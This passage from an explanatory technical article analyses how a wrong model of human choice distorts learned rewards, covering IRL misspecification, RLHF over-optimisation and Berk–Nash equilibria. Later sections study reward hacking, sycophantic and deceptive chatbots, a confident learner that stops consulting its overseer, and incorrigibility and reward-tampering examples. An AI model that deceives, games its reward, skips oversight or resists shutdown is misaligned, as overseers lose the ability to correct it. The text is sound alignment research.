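where the divergence is measured at the true reward and averaged over the situations the person encounters. The published proof has a gap, because it treats one leftover term as a KL divergence although the actions in it come from a different reward. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound and needs log-concavity only for the assumed model. Let D be the divergence between real and predicted choices, as before. D has zero slope at the fitted reward and curves upwards by at least c, so

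D(true reward) ≥ D(fitted reward) + (c/2) × (reward error)²

Rearranging gives a slightly tighter bound that replaces the KL divergence with D(true reward) − D(fitted reward). D(fitted reward) corresponds to the detectable error, so only undetectable error can move the learner away from the true reward.

If people compare all pairs of responses equally often and the learner fits a free score for each response by least squares, the fitted gap between any two scores is off by at most twice the largest error in the log-odds. The error can be larger when comparisons are sparse. For example, if two responses are linked only by a chain of ten comparisons and each log-odds is off by 0.1 in the same direction, the fitted gap between them is off by 1.

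Larger reversals therefore need larger modelling errors in this setting. In the four-response example from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the learned reward reverses people's average preference for a trait. People in that example choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% of the time, and c over b 64% of the time. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 7.3, compared with 0.6 in the earlier three-response example.

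Demonstrations can violate log-concavity even without contrived biases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The likelihood can then have two peaks, and a slight change in behaviour can move the learner's estimate from one to the other.

### What the experiments tested

Hong and colleagues first simulated people in three gridworlds. The person could cross a grid containing lava to reach a goal worth 3, or stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The learner knew the whole reward except the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, when the divergence between real and assumed behaviour was small, the error in the goal's value was also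 small.

They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled data and treated it as the true human behaviour. They gave the learner a model that mixed this policy with near-optimal play, and the reward error fell as the imitation policy's share of the mixture rose.

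These results are encouraging but narrow, because the learner had only one unknown number to infer and each change to its model brought it directly closer to the behaviour it was meant to match. Real improvements may correct one bias and leave another that had been offsetting it. If flattery adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds and lapses subtract 0.4, correcting only for the lapses increases the error from 0.1 to 0.5.

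The theoretical bounds for particular biases are also too loose to give much reassurance. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their bound is 500. A model that picks among five actions at random never has a divergence above ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

### How a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse a reward

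Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour, and they asked when the inferred reward is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality has this guarantee if it is wrong only about the noise level β, but not if it is wrong about anything else. If the inferred reward only has to have the same best policies as the true one, this learner can tolerate anyone who has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best ones. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

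None of these learners is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the environment. Even a nearly correct discount factor is not guaranteed to give a similar ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate proved this when they quantified the sensitivity, although in 2023 they had presumed that the ranking would be similar.

That paper measures how far apart two rewards are with a *STARC distance*. The calculation removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same size, and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate show that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one.

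For example, suppose the earlier commuter, who can walk through a park or along a street, prefers the street by 1, received on the first step, and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.89 per step, while the learner assumes 0.9. The learner cannot rule out a reward that also gives 450 for entering the park and −500 for leaving it one step later, because these amounts cancel at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89 they add 450 − 445 = 5 to the value of the park, so this reward favours the park by 4. A smaller error in the discount factor would require larger amounts to produce the same reversal.

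A wrong belief about the environment can do the same. Suppose a person walks on a slippery floor, where trying to go right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every rightward move then has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. On a floor that isn't slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

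Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in behaviour. If a person barely cares about a choice, they act almost the same under their reward and under its opposite. A tiny change in their behaviour can therefore make the learner infer the opposite reward.

### Why both conclusions can be right

Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits best, and their experiments fix every part of the reward except one number. This excludes rewards like the one with 450 and −500. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted. For example, if only one known transition can have a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

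Their definition of robustness is also a worst-case one, since a single pair of rewards can violate it. A learner whose prior makes huge, nearly cancelling rewards unlikely would usually avoid the commuter's reversal, but because of that prior rather than the choices it observed.

The two groups also measure reward error differently. Suppose the true reward puts A 0.05 above B, and the learned reward puts B 0.05 above A. The parameter error is only 0.1, but the ranking is reversed, which gives the largest possible STARC distance. Conversely, doubling every reward can change the parameters greatly without changing any ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that parameter distance does not show whether a reward is safe to optimise.

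One drawback of a STARC distance is that it ignores how much is at stake. If 0.05 is a trivial amount to the person, choosing B leaves them almost as well off. The reversal matters more if the log-odds are small because the question is hard. For example, two medical answers may look equally good to an annotator even though one is dangerous.

In practice, results probably fall between the two extremes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large reward errors, but better models reduced them. A developer can expect a better model to reduce the reward error on average, but cannot infer from the model's accuracy alone that the learned reward is close to the true one.

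### Near-unanimous comparisons

With pairwise comparisons, similarly small errors in a choice probability can have very different effects. Mistaking 0.50 for 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, but mistaking 0.99 for 0.995 changes them by 0.70. In 200 votes, the second error amounts to counting one vote for the less popular response instead of two.

KL divergence does not fully correct for this. The step from 0.99 to 0.995 gives a divergence of about 0.0015, which near 0.50 would change the log-odds by only 0.11. This difference enters Hong and colleagues' bound through c. For a single Bradley–Terry comparison, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so the bound becomes very loose when people nearly agree.

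The next constructed example uses the earlier model of random choices, with a rate of 1% instead of 20%.

| True reward gap | Choice probability without lapses | With 1% random choices | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.7% | 1.96 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.7% | 3.76 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 5.13 |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 99.5% | 5.28 |

The lapses never change a choice probability by more than about half a percentage point, yet they remove almost half of the largest gap.

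Such errors can spread to pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which people choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. A model that learns 99.99% for the first pair predicts that people would choose A over B 99.5% of the time, while one that learns 98.01% predicts 50%.

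They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot, with DPO on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99% of the examples preferred one animal to a second. They varied how often the second was preferred to a third, and never compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the chatbot's learned preferences from near 0% to near 100%. Not all the jumps occurred where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest this may be due to the chatbot's existing biases or to difficulties in training.

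Near-unanimous comparisons do the most harm when they are the only link between two responses. If other comparisons also connect the two, a Bradley–Terry learner's estimate of the reward gap depends mostly on those. The order within the lopsided pair is rarely in doubt, since choice probabilities of 0.99 and 0.995 both clearly favour the same response. The harm comes from using the size of the gap, for example to rank other responses.

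### Options the person never had

A model can describe fairly accurately how people choose and still be wrong about which options they had. Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where a person demonstrated the best path they knew across a grid with lava, and a robot inferred the reward from that demonstration while assuming a different list of possible paths. The table gives the average loss of true reward compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

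| Error in the robot's list | Is the best path on the person's list? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's paths | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds paths the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds paths the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain if the person would demonstrate the same path from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then zero if each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

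The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst being 24.7. These can occur when the person has only bad paths to choose from and the robot's list contains mostly better ones. The demonstrated path may then be the worst on the robot's list. The robot assumes it is the person's favourite and infers that the person likes lava and long walks.

The number of missing options is a poor predictor of the harm. In a more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's list included one more path, which avoided the lava altogether. This one-path difference lowered the true reward by 0.67.

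Such an error need not be small in KL divergence. Suppose the cheaper peanuts are better by 2 for the earlier shopper, who never noticed them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets gives the purchase of the flashy one a probability of 12%, when the shopper was certain to buy it. The divergence is 2.1 per purchase, and with repeated purchases the robot's estimate of how much the shopper likes the flashy packet grows without limit.

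Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, since the worst results occur only when the robot's list lacks some of the person's paths. The peanuts example shows that a long list can also mislead. The researchers used mostly random choice sets, so their averages do not show how often real people overlook the best option.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

People usually compare responses from the chatbot before it is trained on the learned reward. A response that is rare at that point has little effect on the reward model's accuracy, however wrong its score is. But training can make it common, because a response's odds grow exponentially with its learned reward. If the reward model overrates a response by 4 and the KL penalty λ is 0.5, the error alone multiplies that response's odds against a correctly scored one by e⁸, or about 3,000.

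In a constructed example, a chatbot initially gives ordinary responses 79.9% of the time, good ones 20%, and deceptive ones 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2, respectively. The learned reward matches the true reward for ordinary and good responses but is 2 for deceptive ones.

| KL penalty λ | Share of deceptive responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
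| 1 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.33 | 7.7% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.17 | 67% | 1.66 | −1.00 |

Only about one comparison in 500 would include a deceptive response, so the reward model could look almost perfect on held-out votes. A little training improves the chatbot, but after a certain point more training makes it worse, even though the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

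The same thing happens without any training if a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the average true reward falls from 0.92 with 16 responses to −0.90 with 1,000, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a deceptive response. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves an upper bound on the loss from this method. The bound grows with the largest error in the reward, so it can be high even when the average error is small.

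The effect of reward errors also depends on which responses they affect. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models with errors at different levels of response quality. When the errors affected the best responses, performance could look acceptable at a small KL divergence from the original chatbot, but it collapsed as the divergence grew. Ranking the best responses correctly was enough to guide training well, even if the scores of poor responses were wrong. Errors among top responses are therefore more urgent for a developer to fix than the same errors elsewhere.

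*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that happens to correlate with preference in the data. In one of its examples, RLHF lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the implicit reward in DPO, which has no separate reward model, also departs from what people want when the chatbot moves far from its original policy.

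How far a chatbot can safely move depends on the amount of data as well. Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot and then levels off or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

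√(min{log M, K})

where K is the largest divergence allowed. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises √(log M) by just 22%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its judgements. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in performance. They recommend letting K grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

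That advice assumes the reward error comes from limited data. Their theory treats the labels as either noiseless or generated by a Bradley–Terry model, so more comparisons bring the learner closer to the true reward. A wrong choice model adds an error that does not go away as M grows. In the example with deceptive responses, a developer who kept raising K as more votes came in would eventually pass the point where true reward peaks, unless the new votes also corrected the score of 2.

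## What changes when the learner chooses its questions and acts on the answers

White's theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed source. But reward learners often influence their own data. Some choose the comparison they expect to learn most from, and a chatbot in training writes the responses that people compare. The learner's current beliefs then affect what it observes next. If its model is wrong, its beliefs can settle at any of several endpoints, and the prior can determine which one it reaches.

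### The same people, two different limits

A constructed example reuses the three responses from the DPO discussion. Their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, people's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the learner can only represent rewards of the form (a, −a, 0). The questions are no longer fixed in advance, because the chatbot gives the response it currently ranks highest and people compare it with response 3, a standard fallback answer.

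| | a starts above 0 | a starts below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Response the chatbot gives | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| Real log-odds against response 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted log-odds | a | −a |
| Limit | a = 1 | a = −2 |
| Learned rewards | (1, −1, 0) | (−2, 2, 0) |
| True reward of the chatbot's favourite | 1 | 2 |

The learner that starts above 0 settles on response 1, although response 2 is better. It predicts that people will choose response 2 over response 3 only 27% of the time. The real figure is 88%, but the learner never asks about that pair. Its prediction for the question it does ask is exactly right, so the misfit is zero and more votes only make it more certain. A learner that asked about all three pairs equally often would converge to a = −0.43 from either starting point and rank response 2 first.

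Early votes are noisy, so a learner that starts close to 0 could end up on either side, but a confident one rarely switches. Suppose the learner considers only a = 1 and a = −2, starts 99% sure of a = 1, and gives the response with the highest average reward. It will keep giving response 1 unless the probability of a = 1 falls below two-thirds, which would require the votes to favour a = −2 by a factor of about 50. As long as people compare responses 1 and 3, a = 1 gives the correct probabilities for their votes, so the chance that the votes ever favour a = −2 that strongly is at most about one in 50. The learner therefore has at least about a 98% chance of preferring the wrong response forever.

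### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, gave economists a general way to find such endpoints. Let π(x) be how often the learner takes action x, such as giving a particular response. The divergence of a reward r from the data now depends on that behaviour:

D(r; π) = Σ π(x) · KL(real outcomes of x, outcomes of x that r predicts)

A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour π together with a belief that supports it:

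- Every action the learner takes is best given its belief.
- The belief puts all its probability on rewards that minimise D(r; π).

The second condition applies Berk's result about posteriors to data that the learner's own behaviour produces. It leaves beliefs about untried actions almost unconstrained, because an action with π(x) = 0 drops out of the sum.

Both limits in the table are Berk–Nash equilibria. There is a third at a = 0, where the learner is indifferent and gives response 1 in 62% of cases and response 2 in the other 38%. This equilibrium is unstable because if a rises slightly above 0, the learner gives only response 1, and the votes push a towards 1.

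Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes finitely many actions and outcomes, a model with finitely many parameters, and a prior that rules out none of the parameter values. The learner must also believe that its environment is stable and choose what looks best for the current round. They add small random variations to the payoffs so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. They extend the result to learners that plan ahead, provided that all the best-fitting beliefs predict the same outcomes for the actions taken.

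The theorem does not guarantee that behaviour will settle. In one of the paper's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average, buyers take 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. The seller believes that sales fall linearly with price, but the range of slopes it considers excludes the true one.

When the seller charges 2, the only line that fits the sales predicts that 10 units would sell at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68. The seller raises the price to 10 but sells only 2 units. Every line that fits those sales predicts more revenue at the lower price. Neither price can last, so in the only equilibrium the seller charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one.

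A wrong model can also lead to the right behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. If the worker estimates this rate from how tax varies with income, the estimate is correct on average around the worker's own income, and effort is optimal. If the worker instead assumes that the rate on extra income equals the average rate, the estimate is too low and the worker works too much.

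Experimenting may not remove a bad equilibrium. If the learner that starts above 0 also compares responses 1 and 2 directly, the earlier DPO calculation applies, and the learner still ranks response 1 first unless those comparisons make up more than a third of its questions. In the usual problem of too little exploration, by contrast, trying every option often enough eventually reveals the best one.

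### How far a pseudo-true set narrows things down

With adaptive data there may be no single pseudo-true reward, but the posterior probability of some rewards may still go to zero whatever the learner does. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, shows when this happens for *Thompson sampling*, which draws one candidate from the posterior and takes the action that is best under it. The learner has a finite list of candidates, none of which need be true. Dai defines a pseudo-truth set such that, for every candidate outside the set, some candidate inside fits better by a fixed margin under every possible action. Under this demanding condition, the expected posterior probability outside the set shrinks exponentially.

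The two-reward argument for fixed data still holds when the learner chooses its questions. If one candidate reward fits better than the other under every action, its log-odds against the other rise on average at every step, whatever the learner chooses. The proof also requires a limit on how much one observation can change the log-odds. Votes between two responses meet this requirement when the candidate rewards are finite.

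But the guarantee can be weak. Suppose the list in the three-response example contains many values of a, including 1 and −2. The theorem rules out a = 3, because a = 1 fits better whether the chatbot gives response 1 or response 2. It rules out nothing between −2 and 1, because raising a within that range improves the fit for response 1 and worsens it for response 2, so no value fits better than another on both questions.

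Dai gives a sharper condition. The posterior can settle on a single candidate only if that candidate is among the best-fitting ones at the action it recommends. Only a = 1 and a = −2 meet this condition, and these are also the stable equilibria. The posterior may also keep cycling among several candidates, or end up in different places in different runs.

In simulations where the true payoff had a dip that the learner's model could not represent, the most probable parameters did not converge to one value. The average loss from choosing worse actions stayed bounded and was fairly robust compared with the loss under a correct model. But the theorem guarantees only that this loss stays below some constant, so it does not rule out choosing a bad action forever.

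### Stable misbehaviour from a wrong model

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equilibrium idea to chatbots that agree with users' mistakes. The learner chooses between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and its goal is to win approval. In its model, agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. As with the rewards (a, −a, 0), one number controls both options, so evidence that one option wins approval counts as evidence that the other doesn't.

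If the learner agrees a share π of the time, and the real approval rates are p for agreeing and q for correcting, the best-fitting belief is

θ = π · p + (1 − π) · (1 − q)

The learner agrees if its estimate of θ is above one half and corrects otherwise. Suppose people approve of agreement 60% of the time and of corrections 80% of the time. A learner that always agrees infers θ = 0.6 and expects corrections to win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. A learner that always corrects infers θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting. A learner that has done both moves toward agreeing if it has agreed more than 75% of the time, and toward correcting if it has agreed less often than that.

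If both approval rates are below one half, whichever option the learner tries looks worse than the other. With rates of 30% for agreement and 40% for corrections, a learner that uses only data from its latest behaviour switches back and forth, while one that keeps all its data approaches a mixture in which it agrees a third of the time. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour their theory allows if and only if corrections win approval more than half the time and agreement less than half.

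They contrast this with a learner whose beliefs are correct, which is honest whenever corrections win more approval than agreement. That comparison overstates the benefit of a correct model. A learner with a separate parameter for each option could still start out believing that people approve of only 40% of corrections, always agree, and never learn otherwise. Some of the harm in the 60/80 example therefore comes from not trying the other option, and would remain under a correct model.

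Their model of deception limits the learner's estimate of the risk of being caught. In a constructed example, successful deception is worth 10, honesty 5 and being caught −90, so deception has the higher expected value only if the risk is below 5%. The real risk is 20%. A learner whose estimate cannot go above 3% deceives every time, and its estimate stays at 3% however often people catch it.

If the learner can imagine any risk from 1% to 30%, Xu and colleagues classify both honesty and deception as *rationalizable*, meaning that some belief the learner could form would justify them. This category includes behavior that a Bayesian learner would eventually abandon. If it deceived repeatedly, it would learn that the risk is 20% and stop.

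The theorems follow from these small models, but whether chatbots conflate agreement with accuracy in this way is an empirical question. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on models from six families reproduced the predicted regions of safe and unsafe behaviour. This match is only indirect evidence that the models hold such one-parameter beliefs.

### Training on comparisons of a model's own outputs

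Many developers now train chatbots in rounds. In each round, the current chatbot generates responses, people or an AI judge compare them, and the developer updates the chatbot. This can work well when the model of human choice is right. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows this for a learner that fits a Bradley–Terry reward to all past comparisons and then shifts its policy towards higher rewards. For this learner, the total expected loss from misidentifying the best response stays bounded, however many rounds there are. In a simulation with six possible responses, the loss per round was close to zero well before the hundredth round.

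Kang's proof assumes that the true reward is in the learner's class and that one response is best by a clear margin. It also assumes a KL penalty that is always measured against the original chatbot. This penalty keeps every response's probability within a fixed factor of its original value, so the learner never completely stops sampling any response.

That protection is not enough if the reward class is too small. Suppose the chatbot in the three-response example draws both responses in each comparison from its current policy, starting from equal probabilities. With a penalty of λ = 1, the loop has one endpoint, a = −0.87, where the chatbot gives the best response most often. With λ = 0.2, the loop also has a second stable endpoint, a = 0.95, where 99% of the chatbot's answers are response 1. Response 2 still appears there, but in fewer than 1% of the comparisons between different responses,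 which is too few to outweigh the rest. This wrong endpoint appears once λ falls below about 0.24.

Another kind of trouble arises when people's preferences form a cycle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a method that maximises a response's chance of beating the sampled alternatives, minus a KL penalty. They let the developer draw a share s of the samples from the current chatbot and the rest from a fixed source. The reference for the penalty can also follow the current chatbot, to a degree f between 0 (fixed) and 1 (fully updated). Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a share ½ + m of the votes. The equal mixture of the three is then an unstable endpoint if

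f² + m² · s² / (3λ²) > 1

In the earlier example of three groups of annotators, each winner took 67% of the votes, so m is one-sixth. If all samples come from the current chatbot and the reference stays fixed, the policy oscillates when λ is below 0.096. This threshold rises to 0.22 with f = 0.9, and with f = 1 the policy oscillates at any λ. Their more general theorem guarantees convergence to a single policy from any start if the updates are gentle enough, which here means λ above 0.144 with a fixed reference.

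When preferences are consistent and grow stronger with distance in the ranking, the loop instead concentrates on the top response. With f = 1, the chatbot ends up giving only that response. With a smaller f, it still gives others, but Chen and colleagues show that these can become very rare if the updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current chatbot.

They also simulated the loop on preferences built from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. Oscillation and concentration both increased as predicted. The cycles were partly artificial, because the researchers chose a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses. Even so, only 118 cases were cyclic, compared with 4,924 strongly consistent ones, so concentration is probably the more common outcome.

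### Why a certain learner stops asking

A learner that acts on its beliefs can also ask before acting. Suppose it believes that the value V of an action is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5, and doing nothing is worth 0. It can act at once, or first ask a person who knows V and will approve the action only if V is positive. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average, so the gain from asking is

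E[max(V, 0)] − 0.5 = s · φ(0.5/s) − 0.5 · Φ(−0.5/s)

Here s is the standard deviation of V, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The gain equals the average loss that the person's veto would prevent.

| Standard deviation | Believed chance that the action is harmful | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.042 |
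| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million | 5 in a billion |

The learner calculates the benefit of asking from its beliefs alone. If the action's real value is −1, asking would save a full unit, but a learner whose belief has a standard deviation of 0.1 still estimates the benefit at five billionths of a unit. Almost any drawback to asking, such as taking a second of the person's time, then outweighs the estimated benefit. Planning ahead helps little, because even if one answer settled a million identical decisions, the learner would value it at only 0.005.

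A wrong choice model leads to this situation through ordinary learning. Suppose the action's true value is −0.2, but a bias in people's votes makes it look 0.7 better. More votes then make the learner increasingly confident that the value is 0.5. Once the learner stops asking, it no longer receives the answers that could correct it, so acting without asking can be a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A learner whose error prior leaves a standard deviation of 1 around this estimate would still value a question at 0.20 after any number of biased votes.

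Suppose the person also makes mistakes at a fixed rate, and the learner must follow the person's answer. With a standard deviation of 1, asking remains worthwhile until the error rate reaches 22%, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, an error rate of about one in a hundred million is enough to make acting alone look better.

### Deference when the reward class is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that receives orders, infers the person's reward from them, and decides each time whether to comply. If the robot's model is right, maximising the average reward under its posterior does at least as well in expectation as obeying every order. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise it obeys less often as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best.

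The same decline is harmful if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks some of the features people care about is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still outperformed a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommended erring towards a more complex model.

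A robot that acts on an estimated reward will follow an order only if some reward in its class makes that order the best choice. For the three-response learner, either a or −a is positive unless a is exactly 0, so response 3 is never the single best choice. If response 3 meant switching off, the learner would have no reason to comply, however often people told it to.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) uses this problem to argue against the idea that uncertainty about values makes a system accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that such a system defers when the person's instruction gives it information about which actions are good. In one of Carey's examples, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

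The faulty system is still uncertain, but it prefers the risky action under both possibilities, so no instruction can change its choice. It causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, enough to make the arrangement worse than having no system. An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it. If the system must obey, the person can get an average of 0.9, but only if the system cannot avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey points out that the earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the system's posterior is correct.

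*Human Control* (2023) proves that a system uncertain about the reward shuts down when it should if four conditions all hold. The system must observe everything the person's request depends on except the person's private information, and it must be able to infer that information with certainty. It must also control whether it shuts down, and the person must not request shutdown needlessly. A learner with a wrong choice model can be certain about the person's values and still be wrong, so its certainty does not satisfy the inference condition.

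*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that only maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever, catastrophic states mistakenly give a positive reward, and tampering with the reward signal gives a constant reward more than twice as large as any ordinary one. Such an agent gains more by tampering than by shutting down, whichever state it believes it is in. It is uncertain about the state of the world but has no doubt about the reward, which is wrong.

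## What better models, slower updating and other evidence can repair

Some remedies for a wrong choice model widen the posterior around the same reward, some make the learner converge to a different reward, and some add information that comparisons don't contain. Only the third kind can expose a human bias that looks like part of the reward in comparisons, such as a liking for long answers.

### Slower updating

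A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power τ before combining it with the prior:

P(r | choices) ∝ P(r) · P(choices | r)^τ

Slower updating raises the likelihood to a power τ. Ordinary Bayes has τ = 1, a learner with τ = 0 never learns, and values in between make every vote count for less. In the earlier two-reward argument, the log posterior odds of r₁ against r₂ become roughly τ · n · [D(r₂) − D(r₁)]. A fixed positive τ doesn't change the sign of this expression, so the learner still converges to the same pseudo-true reward, only more slowly. In the example where people choose A 70% of the time, a learner with τ = 0.1 needs 1,000 votes to reach the estimate that an ordinary learner reaches after 100.

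The posterior stops narrowing if the power τ shrinks as votes accumulate. For the three responses with log-odds of 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, suppose τ is 550 divided by the number of votes per pair. The votes then never count for more than 550 per pair, and the learner stays about as uncertain as one with a normal error prior of variance 0.01. This is a simple substitute for an error prior, but only for one centred on zero.

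Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested four ways of choosing the power from the data:

- SafeBayes predicts each observation with a random draw from the tempered posterior based on the earlier ones, and picks the power with the smallest total expected log-loss.
- Information matching equates the expected gain from the data with the gain under a correct model.
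- Bootstrap matching gives the posterior about the same spread as estimates refitted to randomly reweighted data.
- Calibration resamples the data and adjusts the power until 95% intervals contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

When the model was wrong only about the variance of a measurement, bootstrap matching and calibration kept the intervals accurate, while the other two methods' intervals became less accurate as the error grew. In linear regressions with very uneven noise, only calibration reached 95% coverage. The choice of method barely affected the accuracy of the estimates themselves.

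The results for logistic regression matter most here, because Bradley–Terry is a logistic regression. Wu and Martin estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients say a treatment worked. With a severely wrong model, all four methods performed poorly. Even with a mildly wrong model, coverage got worse as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

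Replacing the likelihood with a loss that counts misclassified patients did bring calibration to 95%. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that multiplying a loss by a constant changes only the spread of the posterior, whereas using a different loss can change which parameter the learner converges to. The change may be small. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, 20% of choices are random, and all pairs are equally common. Fitting Bradley–Terry by squared error in the probabilities instead of log-loss raises the learned gap between neighbouring responses from 1.2 to 1.3, but the true gap is 2.

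### Averaging over resampled data

A *bagged posterior* is the average of the posteriors from many resampled copies of the dataset. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem by Huggins and Miller. When each copy is as large as the original dataset, the bagged posterior centres on the same pseudo-true reward as the ordinary posterior, and its covariance is the ordinary posterior covariance plus the sandwich covariance. If the model is right, these two covariances are equal, so the bagged posterior's variance is twice as large as it should be. Using copies twice the size of the original dataset would correct this.

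Unlike tempering, bagging widens the posterior by a different amount in each direction. It also has to resample the right units. In the earlier example of 200 annotators with 50 votes each, the correct standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.067. Resampling whole annotators gives 0.070, but resampling individual votes gives only 0.029.

Bagging also helps when two rewards are equally wrong. In the earlier example of such a tie, only 4% of datasets left the probability of each reward between 1% and 99% after 10,000 votes. Bagging the posterior raises that share to about 98%. Tempering with τ = 0.1 raises it to 41%, but the tempered share falls towards zero with more votes.

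The method requires a separate fit for each resampled copy of the data. Fan and colleagues speed this up by using a fast approximation to each posterior, but this would still take a lot of computation for a large reward model.

### When ordinary Bayes misses the best model

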